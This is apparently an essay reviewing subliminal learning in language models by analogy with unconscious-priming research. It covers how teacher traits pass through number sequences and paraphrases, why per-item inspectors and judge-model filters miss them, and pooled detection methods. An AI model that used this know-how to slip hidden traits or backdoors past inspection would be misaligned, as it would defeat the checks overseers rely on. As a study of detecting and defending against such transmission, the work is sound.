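Older studies rarely published individual response times, so for these Meyen and colleagues estimate d′ from the reported t value, which is the average priming effect divided by its standard error. Apart from a small-sample correction, the formula is

d′ ≈ t × √((q² + 4/K) / N)

where N is the number of participants, K is the number of trials each one did, and q² is the variance in true sensitivity between people, relative to the variance between trials. Multiplying by the square root removes the growth in t that comes only from collecting more data.

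In a 1998 number-priming experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, 12 participants did 512 trials each, and t was about 6.1. With the correction, the formula gives a d′ of 0.29, or roughly 56% correct on a single trial. Two direct tasks in the same study gave d′ values of 0.2 and 0.3.

Meyen and colleagues reanalysed 15 influential studies that had claimed higher sensitivity in the indirect task than in the direct task, across 44 comparisons. They deliberately favoured the original claims by using the largest q² they considered plausible, which raises the indirect d′, and by taking the lower score when a study had two direct tasks. Only 8 comparisons supported the claim, 35 showed no significant difference, and 1 significantly favoured the direct task. No study had support for all of its claims.

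Those 35 comparisons do not establish that the sensitivities were equal. Dehaene's group tested so few people in the direct task that a true gap of 0.25 had only a 46% chance of being detected. The reanalysis removes much of the evidence for superior unconscious processing but is too imprecise to rule it out.

Meyen and colleagues showed how easily the standard reasoning goes wrong. In a simulation with that study's sample sizes, they gave both tasks a true d′ of 0.25. The standard reasoning found an indirect advantage in 48.6% of runs, although none existed. Comparing the two sensitivities found one in 4.7%.

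Zerweck and colleagues ran larger experiments to test this. In the Tübingen experiment, d′ was 0.23 when calculated from participants' answers and 0.27 when calculated from their response times. The difference was not significant. The experiment had a 91% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25, so the result is some evidence against a difference that large.

They also varied how long the prime stayed on screen, with a separate group for each duration. At 40 ms, the priming effect was significant (p = 0.006) and classification was not (p = 0.12), so by the standard reasoning the processing would count as unconscious. But d′ was 0.17 in both tasks. With more visible primes, people's answers were more accurate than classifications based on their response times. At 80 ms, people classified 75% of primes correctly, while classifications based on their response times were correct on only 55%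 of trials.

Zerweck and colleagues report no evidence for unconscious processing of numbers. This is a fair conclusion, but equal sensitivities don't prove that one process produced both results. Response times also depend on the target, attention and how quickly the finger moves. These add noise, so the brain may take in more about the prime than we can detect from response times.

The method can also give positive results. Meyen and colleagues cite an experiment with coloured primes that found a clear indirect advantage. However, Meyen's *Missing Evidence for Implicit Recognition* applied the method to 20 contextual cuing studies, and none showed an indirect advantage. Meyen and Franz's *Better evidence for unconscious priming* recommends looking for an indirect advantage together with a change in the display that improves people's answers while shrinking the priming effect. That combination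 would be hard to explain with a single process.

### From one sequence to 10,000

Work on subliminal learning also compares results from different amounts of data. The student picks up the preference after training on 10,000 sequences, while the inspector is scored on judging one at a time. The inspector's failure to tell the two teachers' sequences apart therefore doesn't show that the student is affected by something the inspector cannot detect.

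A participant in a priming study who presses the key a thousand times still gains only a few milliseconds each time, and the experimenter averages the trials. A student model accumulates the signal during training. Each batch of sequences changes its weights slightly, and changes in a shared direction add up while random ones partly cancel. The student's new preference can therefore be large even if each sequence contributes very little. The criticism of priming studies gives reason to doubt that no inspector could have predicted this preference, but not that the preference exists.

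Suppose that the AUC of 0.53 from van der Weijden and colleagues is real, although the size of their test is unknown. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.53) ≈ 0.106

Now suppose an inspector adds up the scores of n sequences, all from the same teacher. The gap between the two teachers' expected totals is n times as large as for one sequence. If the sequences are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of n. Dividing one by the other gives

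d′ for n sequences = √n × d′ for one sequence

| Sequences added together | d′ | AUC | Correct guesses about the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 61% |
| 100 | 1.06 | 0.77 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10.6 | Almost 1 | All but about 1 in 20 million |

The last figure is only a rough estimate because it depends on the far tails of the bell curve. Still, a classifier that barely beats guessing on one sequence could identify the source of a whole dataset almost every time.

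Amram's base-model scores allow a rough check of the square-root rule. Their AUC of 0.62 on one sequence corresponds to a d′ of 0.43. From that, the rule predicts an AUC of 0.95 for 30 sequences, and the measured value was 0.96. The judge models scored well below that, so more data helps an inspector only if the inspector can combine it well.

The student's sensitivity can be measured on the same scale. In a hypothetical case, students trained on fresh datasets from the owl teacher name the owl in 38% of answers on average, control students do so in 10%, and both groups have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Their answers would then distinguish the two teachers with a d′ of about 4.7, less than half of what the weak classifier could achieve with the same 10,000 sequences.

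### Where the calculation fails

If the classifier's true AUC is 0.5, d′ stays zero however many sequences the inspector adds, though another classifier might still find a difference.

Sequences may also fail to be independent. When two known teachers answer randomly chosen requests one at a time, independence is a reasonable assumption. But an inspector usually wants to distinguish a teacher with a trait from any harmless teacher, and harmless teachers differ too. One may have a different system prompt or some extra training in mathematics, which shifts the scores of all its sequences together. If r is the correlation that this creates between the scores of two sequences from the same dataset, then

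d′ for n sequences = d′ for one sequence × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

With a correlation of only 0.01 between sequences, 10,000 sequences provide about as much information as 99 independent ones, and d′ cannot rise above 1.06. Pooling makes a detector more sensitive to every consistent difference, including harmless ones.

The inspector also needs something to compare the data with, such as sequences labelled with the teacher model that produced them. A company that generates its own training data can get a comparison set by sending the same requests to the original model. Someone who downloads a dataset from an unknown source may not be able to do this, and an inspector who doesn't know which trait to look for can't label examples of it.

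### Detectors that use the whole dataset

Some methods work without labels. The prompt search by Hu and colleagues, for example, uses the original model as its reference. The model's average prediction loss on the number data was 0.516 with its default prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's real prompt, and 0.437 with the prompts the search recovered. Models given the recovered prompts named the target animal 88% of the time, up from 5% with the default prompt.

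Hu and colleagues also tried the search on data that did not come from a teacher model with a trait. They started with about 740,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as preferred, and kept the 25,000 pairs whose preferences best fitted a hidden instruction. One instruction described an evil AI and another a sycophantic one. They ran the search three times on each of five models. For almost every model, at least one run produced a prompt from which another language model could often guess the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the search almost always returned generic prompts, so false positives were rare.

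However, a single prompt can describe only the most prominent effects of a dataset, and the model's output sometimes includes made-up details. For example, one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data included a warning about carbohydrates.

Pooling also has to use the right quantity. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* tests two quantities that an inspector could compute before training: the average of the original model's activations (its internal activity as it processes the data) and the average of the gradients (which indicate how training on the data would change the model). When a teacher's preference came from a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations, the average gradients correlated with that vector, but the average activations revealed nothing. Students of teachers with a system prompt did not show the same pattern of internal changes,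 so a detector built for one kind of teacher may miss the other.

The method that Egan and colleagues published in October 2026, called STIFLE, pools whole datasets. The teacher writes each dataset for a different task, so training a copy of the original model on each gives one weight update (the change in all the trained weights) per task. The inspector averages the updates and then favours directions in which they agree:

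estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average update

S is the covariance matrix of the updates, which describes how they vary from task to task. If two directions vary independently, applying the inverse of S divides the average change in each direction by the variance in that direction. In a made-up example with three tasks, the updates move 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in the trait direction and 2, 5 and 8 units in the direction of a useful skill. The skill has the larger average change, 5 compared with 1, but dividing by the variances gives the skill a score of 0.83 and the trait a score of 150.

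Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the trait direction under three assumptions. The trait must change the weights by similar amounts in every task, while skills vary much more. The trait's strength must not rise and fall with any skill. The remaining task-specific changes must be unrelated to one another so that they average out. The inspector doesn't have to specify the trait, but must have the original model and know that all the datasets came from the same teacher.

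The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animals and ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of names and minerals, computer code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks and removed it from the student's update. The preference disappeared, and performance held up on all nine tasks where they could measure it. To find out what the direction represented, they then subtracted more of it. At roughly five to eight times the amount needed to remove it, the model mentioned the animal even when answering questions such as what the capital of France is. Subtracting that much pushes the model in the opposite direction from training, so these answers show which animal the preference involves but not whether the model favors it.

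The experiments fit the assumptions well because the teacher had the same system prompt in every task, but the strength of the preference still varied. With news summaries, students of the whale-loving teacher named the whale almost every time, while the giraffe preference did not transfer at all. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers this unevenly is less dangerous because students will not show it reliably. Their argument is less reassuring about backdoors, which they did not test. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and it could do harm even if it appeared rarely.

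The method also returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, so the inspector has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues report no trials with datasets from a teacher without a trait, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

### What stays hidden

The claim that number sequences hide a trait from item-by-item inspection is fairly well supported. Even Amram's base model, which had descriptions of both possible teachers, was often wrong about which one had produced a single sequence. The broader claim that no inspection can find the trait is wrong, since people have now recovered animal preferences from whole datasets without being told what to look for.

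They needed the original model to do it, and Egan also needed several datasets known to share a teacher. Someone with only a file of numbers would find it much harder. Knowing that a dataset came from an owl-loving teacher is a reason to discard all 10,000 sequences, but it helps little in choosing individual ones to delete.

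## Removing suspicious items and testing what is left

In most experiments on subliminal learning, a filter or judge model removes texts that hint at the trait, and the student trains on the rest. The experimenter then concludes that any preference the student acquires came from data without a trace of the trait. In many priming studies, the experimenter similarly drops the participants who noticed the primes and calls any priming effect among the rest unconscious. Because awareness tests misclassify some participants, this procedure can produce an "unconscious" effect where none exists.

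### Why low scorers may have seen the primes

A participant's score on an awareness test depends partly on what they saw and partly on luck. Somebody who saw nothing will usually score near chance, but so will somebody who saw a little and guessed badly. A researcher who keeps only the low scorers therefore ends up with a group that had worse luck than average and saw more than its scores suggest. If these people took the test again, their luck would probably be ordinary and their average score would rise, an effect called regression to the mean.

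Shanks simulated 200 people to show how misleading it can be. Each has some hidden knowledge of the primes, S, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The priming effect X and the awareness score Y both depend on it:

X = 100S + 30e₁

Y = 0.3S + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are separate random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People with no knowledge of the primes (S = 0) average 0 on both measures, so the simulation contains no unconscious priming.

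The average priming effect was 101, and the correlation between priming and awareness was 0.28. Shanks then kept only the people with awareness scores of zero or below. Their priming effect still averaged 64 (95% confidence interval 43 to 85). A researcher who didn't know how the data were generated would have reported strong unconscious priming.

A short formula predicts roughly how much priming remains:

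z(X) = r · z(Y)

In this model, people with awareness scores of zero or below have an average awareness z-score of −0.99, meaning they are 0.99 standard deviations below the group average. Because the correlation between awareness and priming is 0.28, their average priming should be only 0.28 standard deviations below the group's. One standard deviation of priming is about 104, so their expected priming effect is about 29 below the group average of 101, or 72, which is within the interval Shanks found. By the same equations, their measured awareness averages about −0.7, but their true awareness averages about 0.2, not far below the whole group's 0.3.

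The weaker the correlation, the more priming remains after the selection. If the awareness test is no better than a coin toss, the people it labels unaware show the full priming effect.

Shanks sees this pattern in a much-cited experiment by Clark and Squire, in which people heard a sound before a puff of air hit their eye and could learn to blink in advance. When the sound and the puff overlapped in time, even people who seemed unaware of the connection learned to blink. When there was a gap between them, only aware people learned. The formula predicts both results, because awareness and learning were almost uncorrelated in the overlapping version and correlated at about 0.7 in the version with a gap. Shanks admits that the formula doesn't explain why the correlations differed.

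Many experimenters select trials instead of people, keeping those on which the participant reports not seeing the prime, which is closer to filtering a dataset. In Shanks's model of this selection, a prime that the participant sees produces 100 ms of priming and an unseen one produces none. Suppose the participant sees half of the primes and gives the wrong report 31% of the time. Then the participant actually saw the prime on 31% of the trials reported as unseen, and those reported as unseen show an average of 31 ms of priming.

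Researchers can check for regression to the mean by testing the selected people again. Shanks did this with data from a contextual cuing experiment, in which 40 people had to say which quarter of the screen hid the target. In the first half of the awareness test, 14 of them scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing, but they had responded 116 ms faster to repeated arrangements, so they looked like unconscious learners. In the second half, 9 of the 14 did better and 2 did worse. The group's average rose by 8 percentage points, to above chance.

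### The dispute over unconscious arithmetic

In 2012, Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people can do arithmetic unconsciously. They showed a subtraction such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" to one eye while rapidly changing patterns shown to the other eye hid it. Participants then read a visible number aloud. In the experiment that Shanks examined, they were about 11 ms faster on average when the number was the correct answer.

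However, most of the 42 participants had seen something. When asked whether the first digit of the hidden subtraction was odd or even, they were right about 65% of the time, and 34 of them scored above 50%. Sklar's group excluded 25 people and found an effect of about 15 ms in the remaining 17.

Shanks calculated what regression to the mean alone would produce. The 17 people were 0.785 standard deviations below the group average in awareness, and the correlation between awareness and priming was 0.198, so they should have been 0.155 standard deviations below average in priming. They were 0.181 above it, but the 95% interval, from −0.163 to 0.525, just included the prediction. The data are therefore compatible with no unconscious arithmetic, although the sample is so small that they don't rule out many other possibilities.

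In *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021) replied that Shanks had overestimated the problem. They argued that regression to the mean exaggerates unconscious priming only if people who see more of the primes also show more priming, and that many studies find no such relationship. They also pointed out that their awareness test was reliable, so most of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than luck.

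According to Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022), in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, this reply misidentified the error. Choosing people by their awareness scores does not bias the measurement of their priming. It makes them look less aware than they are, by an amount that depends on the reliability of the awareness test:

true awareness of subgroup = group average − reliability × (group average − subgroup's measured average)

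In the arithmetic experiment, the whole group averaged 65% and the 17 selected people averaged 50%. Sklar and colleagues put the reliability of their awareness tests between 0.7 and 0.9, which implies a true accuracy of 51.5 to 54.5% for the 17. If the reliability were 0.37, as in the contextual cuing test, their true accuracy would be about 59%. Rothkirch and colleagues found reliabilities below 0.5 in many other studies but agree that the bias is negligible when a test is very reliable.

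They are right about which measurement the selection biases. But Sklar and colleagues also make a valid point, part of which is conceded in a footnote to the reply. If seeing the primes makes no difference to priming, a few misclassified people will not inflate the estimate for those who really saw nothing. However, a noisy awareness test also weakens the observed correlation between awareness and priming, so a weak correlation is poor evidence that seeing the primes makes no difference. In another of the 2012 arithmetic experiments, the supposedly unaware people scored 52% on the awareness test (95% interval 51 to 54%), which is above chance even before any correction.

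In 2023, another research group tried to measure the contamination directly, using data from 12 studies. They created artificial versions of the datasets in which people who were almost certainly unaware showed no priming. They then redrew everyone's awareness score with new random error and recorded how much "unconscious" priming appeared only because aware people scored below the cut-off. A real unconscious effect should be larger than almost all of these artificial ones. Two of the five published effects that were significant in the original analyses passed this test.

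The choice of analysis can decide the result even within one dataset. Stein, van Gaal and Fahrenfort (2024), in *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming*, ran an experiment on semantic priming, where the prime and target are related in meaning, and varied how long the prime stayed on the screen. They showed that selecting unaware cases after collecting the data, using too little data and relying on ordinary significance tests can make priming look unconscious when it is not. Comparing priming directly with awareness, using Bayesian tests and collecting more data can prevent this error. They count their own earlier experiments among those that fall short.

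Stockart and colleagues agreed almost unanimously that experimenters should examine the effect of misclassification. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, want experimenters to stop selecting trials altogether. In their own data, people identified 59% of primes correctly on trials where they gave the lowest visibility rating, and 68.8% over all trials. Schmidt's group argues that low ratings do not show that the display was hard to see, because even somebody who sees the primes fairly well will find some trials ambiguous and rate them low. Correcting for regression to the mean moves the estimate of awareness further above chance, which further weakens the unconscious interpretation.

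Experiments can find evidence of unconscious priming without selection. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues compared priming and awareness directly in each participant, and found that priming was stronger than awareness in three of six participants when the interval between prime and mask was short. This result supports unconscious priming only if the awareness task was at least as sensitive as the priming task.

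### What a filter leaves behind

Filters also misclassify some texts. Suppose a teacher model writes 10,000 texts and 500 of them reveal its preference for owls. A judge model catches 90% of the revealing texts and wrongly removes 2% of the others.

| | Revealing | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the teacher | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Removed by the judge | 450 | 190 | 640 |
| Left for training | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |

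The judge has done well, but 50 of the 9,360 remaining texts are still revealing. If a student trained on the remaining texts comes to prefer owls, the preference may have come from those 50.

Running the same judge again may not help. If it misses texts at random, a second pass would catch about 45 of the 50. If it always misses the same ones, perhaps because it doesn't recognise an allusion to Athena's bird, a second pass would catch none. In that case, reporting that the judge found nothing in the training data would add no information, because the data would contain only texts the judge had already passed.

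In priming studies, a retest exposes the random error behind regression to the mean, because people's luck changes. But a judge model used to filter training data may make mostly the same errors on a retest, so the data can look clean even if it isn't. Rothkirch and colleagues similarly warn that awareness tests can be reliable without measuring awareness well.

Filtering has one clear advantage over dropping trials from an analysis, because texts removed before training cannot directly affect the student model. In a priming study, the participant has already seen every prime by the time the experimenter decides which trials to drop.

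It also matters how much a revealing text teaches the student compared with an ordinary one, just as Sklar and colleagues asked whether seeing the primes increases priming. If the 50 revealing texts influence the student's preference no more than any other 50, leaving them in doesn't undermine the conclusion, but if they influence it hundreds of times more, they could account for the whole effect.

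### When there are no words to miss

Psychologists could avoid selection by making a stimulus hard for everyone to see on every trial. Shanks contrasts two classic experiments. Peirce and Jastrow asked people to compare slightly different pressures on a finger, then picked out the trials on which people reported no confidence and found that they still did better than guessing. Sidis placed people so far from a card that they could see only a blurred spot, and asked them to name the letter or number on it. They also did better than guessing, and Sidis could count every trial.

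Number sequences offer a similar solution, because a filter that allows only digits and punctuation removes any mention of owls. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) used such a filter over ten generations of models. The first teacher was a model with a preference for owls, and each later generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on numbers generated by the previous model. In all three separate chains of models, the model still expressed the preference at generation ten.

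This is strong evidence against leaked words as the explanation. Numbers can have meanings, so Cloud's group removed those with negative associations when it tested misalignment. But it is hard to think of a number that means "owl", and even harder to see how one would have kept its influence through ten rounds of training.

Results with ordinary text are less certain. Egan and colleagues found that animal preferences transferred in all eight of their new tasks, but some of these tasks produce prose, and their judge model could have missed allusions to the animal. An independent check would be especially useful for the news summaries, which passed on the whale preference strongly.

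Paraphrasing the data doesn't rule out veiled references to the trait either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence and found that students trained on paraphrased data still acquired the trait in many cases. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, so it would also keep a veiled reference to whales.

### Faithful paraphrases of hostile sentences

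In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tried to set the meaning of the training text in advance. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about microscopes, and the teacher's only task was to paraphrase them. Both teacher and student were GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. One kind of teacher had a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal and fill its answers with that love. The neutral teacher had no system prompt. The paraphrasing instruction conflicted with the animal prompt by telling the teacher to preserve the original meaning exactly and keep its own views out.

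Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the experimenters discarded any that scored 0.95 or below. They also removed texts containing words from a list for each animal. The dolphin list included "ocean", "swim" and "fin". They then trained each student on 10,000 paraphrases and asked it each of the usual 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

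For a harder test, Claude wrote sentences expressing dislike of dolphins and of eagles, 1,000 for each animal. The dolphin-loving teacher, for example, had to paraphrase claims that dolphins are vicious bullies. The experimenters could not apply the animal word lists, since the sentences were about the animals. They chose dolphins and eagles because those preferences had transferred most strongly with unrelated sentences.

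| Animal | Sentences | Neutral teacher's student | Animal-loving teacher's student | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | Unrelated | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | Unrelated | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | Unrelated | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | Unrelated | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |
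| Dolphin | Hostile | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.1 (11.6 to 24.6) |
| Eagle | Hostile | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 (7.5 to 18.1) |

The intervals reflect differences between the 50 questions, not between repeated training runs. The effect is clear for two animals, small for two others and uncertain for owls. In earlier runs with a different paraphrasing instruction, preferences for dogs and flies did not transfer detectably.

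The hostile sentences had almost no effect on the size of the transfer, but they also had little influence on the neutral teacher's students. After training on thousands of complaints about dolphins, such a student named the dolphin in 34.4% of its answers, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model. Gisler and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing is a mechanical task that puts little pressure on a model's preferences. The experiment therefore does not show that subliminal learning can overcome a strong opposing influence.

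This result makes leakage a less plausible explanation. If thousands of openly hostile sentences barely changed the student's preference, a few accidentally friendly ones seem unlikely to have raised it by 18 points. However, the student may learn more from a paraphrase that changes the original's meaning than from a faithful one. When the original sentence attacks dolphins and the paraphrase softens the attack, the student cannot predict the softening from the original, so it has to learn it.

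The experimenters checked for such softening by having a second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescore 4,000 paraphrases from each teacher on each set of sentences. For the hostile sentences, they told it to look for reversed or weakened criticism. It rejected 1.1 to 2.1% of the paraphrases the first judge had accepted. The experimenters read the rejected paraphrases from the animal-loving teachers and found seven softened or reversed sentences about dolphins and two about eagles. In one, "brutal predators" had become "fierce hunters". In another, a proposal to take money away from dolphins had become one to give them more.

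At these rates, 10,000 training texts would contain about 30 such sentences for dolphins and 10 for eagles, not far from the 50 leftovers in the made-up example. These counts are minimums, because the second judge may have missed some too. Both judges and the teacher came from OpenAI, so they may share blind spots. The judges' scores were only moderately correlated, at 0.46 to 0.62, which could mean that their errors differ or that at least one of them is noisy. The paper acknowledges that no independent readers checked whether the paraphrases were faithful.

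The word counts also hint at a difference in tone. In paraphrases of the unrelated sentences, the dolphin-loving teacher used "enjoy" eight times and the neutral teacher once. For the eagle-loving teacher, the count was nine to zero. Both animal-loving teachers also used "harmony" more often. These counts are tiny, and a search through thousands of words will find some that differ by chance, so the researchers ran no significance tests on them. But a cheerful tone might be expected from a model told to fill its answers with love, and a judge checking for faithful meaning could easily let it pass. Tone alone would not explain why one student chose dolphins and another chose eagles.

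The paraphrase study makes it unlikely that obvious references explain the whole effect. It does not rule out faint differences in meaning or tone, so the number experiments remain better evidence that a trait can pass without any words that refer to it.

### Checks that could find the leak

Shanks recommends using one awareness measure to choose the unaware people and an independent one to estimate how aware they are. The odd and even trials of a single test are enough, because chance affects each half independently. When a filter removes suspicious training data, the judge that checks what is left needs to make different mistakes from the one that did the filtering, so it should be a model from another developer, a trained classifier or a group of human readers.

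With two judges, an experimenter can estimate how many revealing texts both have missed, in the way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then fishing again. In the made-up example, the first judge finds 450 of the 500 revealing texts. Suppose a second judge works through the original 10,000 and finds 400, of which 360 are among the first judge's 450, and human readers confirm that all of these texts are revealing. The estimated total is

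450 × 400 / 360 = 500

so about 50 slipped past the first judge, and 10 slipped past both.

The calculation gives too low an estimate if the judges tend to miss the same texts. If all 400 of the second judge's finds were among the first judge's 450, the estimate would be 450 × 400 / 400 = 450, and the filtered data would appear clean even though 50 revealing texts remained. The experimenter can test for this by adding revealing texts of several kinds, some obvious and some subtle, and checking whether both judges miss the same ones.

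Another check is to filter the data more and more strictly, train a student on each version, and plot the effect against the number of revealing texts left. The table shows the results expected under two extreme explanations if the effect starts at 20 percentage points and each revealing text contributes equally.

| Revealing texts left among 10,000 | Effect if they cause all of it | Effect if hidden patterns cause all of it |
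|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 250 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 2 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 0.2 points | 20 points |

Every student should train on the same number of texts, or the effect might shrink because stricter filters leave less data. Gisler and colleagues already have a fidelity score for each paraphrase, but they report results for only one cut-off, 0.95. Training new students with cut-offs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99 would start to show how the effect changes as the filter gets stricter.

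A judge that did not do the filtering has to count the revealing texts that remain, and the count has to be fairly accurate. Random error in the count flattens the line fitted through the points, which makes the estimated effect at zero revealing texts too large. Priming researchers face the same problem when they estimate how much priming would remain at zero awareness. Schmidt and colleagues also object to extrapolating from clearly visible primes to supposedly invisible ones.

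If the effect stayed level as filtering removed the remaining revealing texts, it would be hard to defend leakage as the explanation. If the effect shrank, the result would be more ambiguous, because strict filters might also remove the texts that carry most of the hidden pattern. The experimenter could then take the 40 revealing texts that the first judge missed and the second judge found, mix them into 9,960 texts from a neutral teacher, and train a new student. If that student showed no increased preference for owls, those 40 texts alone would not be enough to explain the effect.

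## What the trained model is compared with

Experiments measure an increase in a student model's preference for owls against some other model, and the choice of that model determines what the experiment can show. Psychologists faced a similar choice of comparison around 1990, when subliminal self-help tapes were an industry worth more than $50 million. Buyers often said the tapes worked, but nobody knew what they would have said about a tape without the messages.

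### Tapes with the wrong labels

Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested the tapes in three runs of one experiment, reported together in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991). All 237 participants wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem. Pratkanis, who helped carry out the first run, describes it in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (1992). Every tape played classical music. The manufacturer said that the self-esteem tapes also contained inaudible messages such as "I have high self-worth and high self-esteem", and that the memory tapes contained messages about remembering. The volunteers took three memory tests and three self-esteem tests, listened every day for five weeks, and then took memory and self-esteem tests again.

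The experimenters had switched the labels on half of the tapes, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were playing self-esteem messages, and vice versa.

Neither kind of tape had its claimed effect. Memory and self-esteem scores both rose for everybody. More than a third of the participants believed they had improved specifically in the area named on the label.

If all the tapes had been labelled correctly, they would have seemed to work. People with memory tapes would have scored higher on memory tests after a month, and many would have said that their memory was better. Switching labels separates the effect of the messages from the effect of expectation. Two people with tapes labelled "memory" expect the same thing, so if only one of the tapes contains memory messages, a consistent difference in memory scores between such people must come from the messages. Greenwald's group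 found no such difference.

The researchers called the general improvement a placebo effect. However, everyone in the experiment had a tape, so people may have got better at the tests with practice. Volunteers may also have signed up when they felt unusually forgetful or low, and then recovered anyway. A later experiment, *Subliminal Messages for Increasing Self-Esteem*, gave one group only music and had another wait without a tape. Every group improved except the one that waited, which makes practice and the passage of time less likely explanations, at least for self-esteem.

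People can even report the effects of a message that nobody sent. Pratkanis recounts that in 1958 Canadian television flashed "Phone Now" 352 times during a popular programme, and telephone use did not rise. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, nearly 500 wrote in. None guessed correctly, but almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty. They had probably heard of James Vicary, an advertising man who claimed to have sold popcorn and Coke with hidden messages in a cinema and later admitted that he had made the study up.

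### What each comparison rules out

Fine-tuning a model on almost anything changes its answers to open questions, whether or not the data carry a trait. This is similar to the improvement that all participants showed. Expectation is less of a worry, because a student model has no label to read.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports this drift in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and Zhong trained students on numbers from 30 teachers, each told to love a different colour. Before training, the model gave blue 88.5% of the total probability it assigned to the 30 colours. Early in training, after 43 steps, blue was less likely in the students of 29 of the 30 teachers, and most other colours were more likely.

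If blue's share falls, the combined share of the other 29 colours must rise. If blue fell from 88.5% to 80%, their share would rise from 11.5% to 20%. A researcher who compared the emerald teacher's student only with the untrained model might well find that emerald had gained, but many colours that were not in the teacher's prompt would have gained too.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
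|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | The model already had the preference | Training on any numbers would have had the same effect |
| Control student | Training on numbers is enough | Any prompt about loving an animal would have had the same effect |
| Student given another trait | Any such prompt is enough | The two traits may be related |
| Student from another base model | The data contain a clue that any model could learn from | The other model may be a poor learner |

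An experimenter who has a control student can compare the two students' answers question by question, as Gisler and colleagues did for paraphrases. Students may often answer "wolf" to a question such as "Which single animal speaks to your soul?", whichever teacher wrote their data. Subtracting the control student's score on the same question removes this effect, and averaging the differences across the 50 questions gives a more precise result than comparing the two students' overall averages.

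The control student matters most when the effect is small. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control student did. By contrast, the student of a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Ordinary drift is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

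Control teachers usually have no system prompt, though, so they differ from the trait teacher in more than the favourite animal. Zhao and Zhong used a more closely matched control in an experiment on teachers prompted to love two colours. The control teacher's prompt also began "You love two colors", but it did not name the colours.

An owl teacher's student and an eagle teacher's student differ only in their teacher's animal, much as the memory and self-esteem tapes differed only in their messages. The original chart from Cloud's group included students of teachers with other favourite animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues left this comparison out because the chart's legend did not explain it and the values seemed to be near zero for most animals. But they had already trained students for ten animals and asked each one for its favourite, so without any new training they could have counted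 how often the panda teacher's student named the eagle.

Training a student from another base model tests whether the number sequences contain a readable reference to owls. A model from another company should be able to learn from such a reference too, so it becomes a poor explanation if only students that share the teacher's starting point acquire the preference. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) used copies of the same model as teacher and student because Cloud's group had found stronger effects that way.

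A failure to transfer is informative only if the other model can learn a preference from this kind of training. In the reproduction, Ministral 8B learned almost nothing even from teachers that were copies of itself. If it also learned nothing from a Qwen teacher, that would be weak evidence that Qwen's data contained no leak.

### Scoring every student on every trait

In 2026, one researcher proposed putting several of these comparisons into a single table, called a confusion matrix. It has a row for each student and a column for each trait, and each cell holds the student's score on that trait minus the untrained model's score. The proposal describes each cell as a sum:

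score = overall mean + student effect + trait effect + γ (on the diagonal only) + noise

The student effect accounts for a student that scores high or low on everything, and the trait effect accounts for a trait that rises or falls in every student. The diagonal cells are those where a student is tested on its own teacher's trait, and γ (gamma) is the extra amount in those cells beyond these two effects. A γ clearly above zero means that students tend to acquire their own teacher's trait in particular.

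Here is an invented example with three animals and no noise. The numbers are changes from the untrained model in percentage points.

| | Names the owl | Names the wolf | Names the dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl teacher's student | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| Wolf teacher's student | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Dolphin teacher's student | 2 | 1 | 23 |

All three students named the dolphin more often, although only one had a teacher that preferred dolphins. That student's rate rose by 23 points, and the other two rose by 14 and 12. The dolphin preference seems to have transferred best, but the owl teacher's student also increased its rate for dolphins more than its rate for owls.

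When every cell of the table is filled, the best-fitting γ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others:

γ = (13 + 10 + 23)/3 − (2 + 14 + 1 + 12 + 2 + 1)/6 = 15.3 − 5.3 = 10

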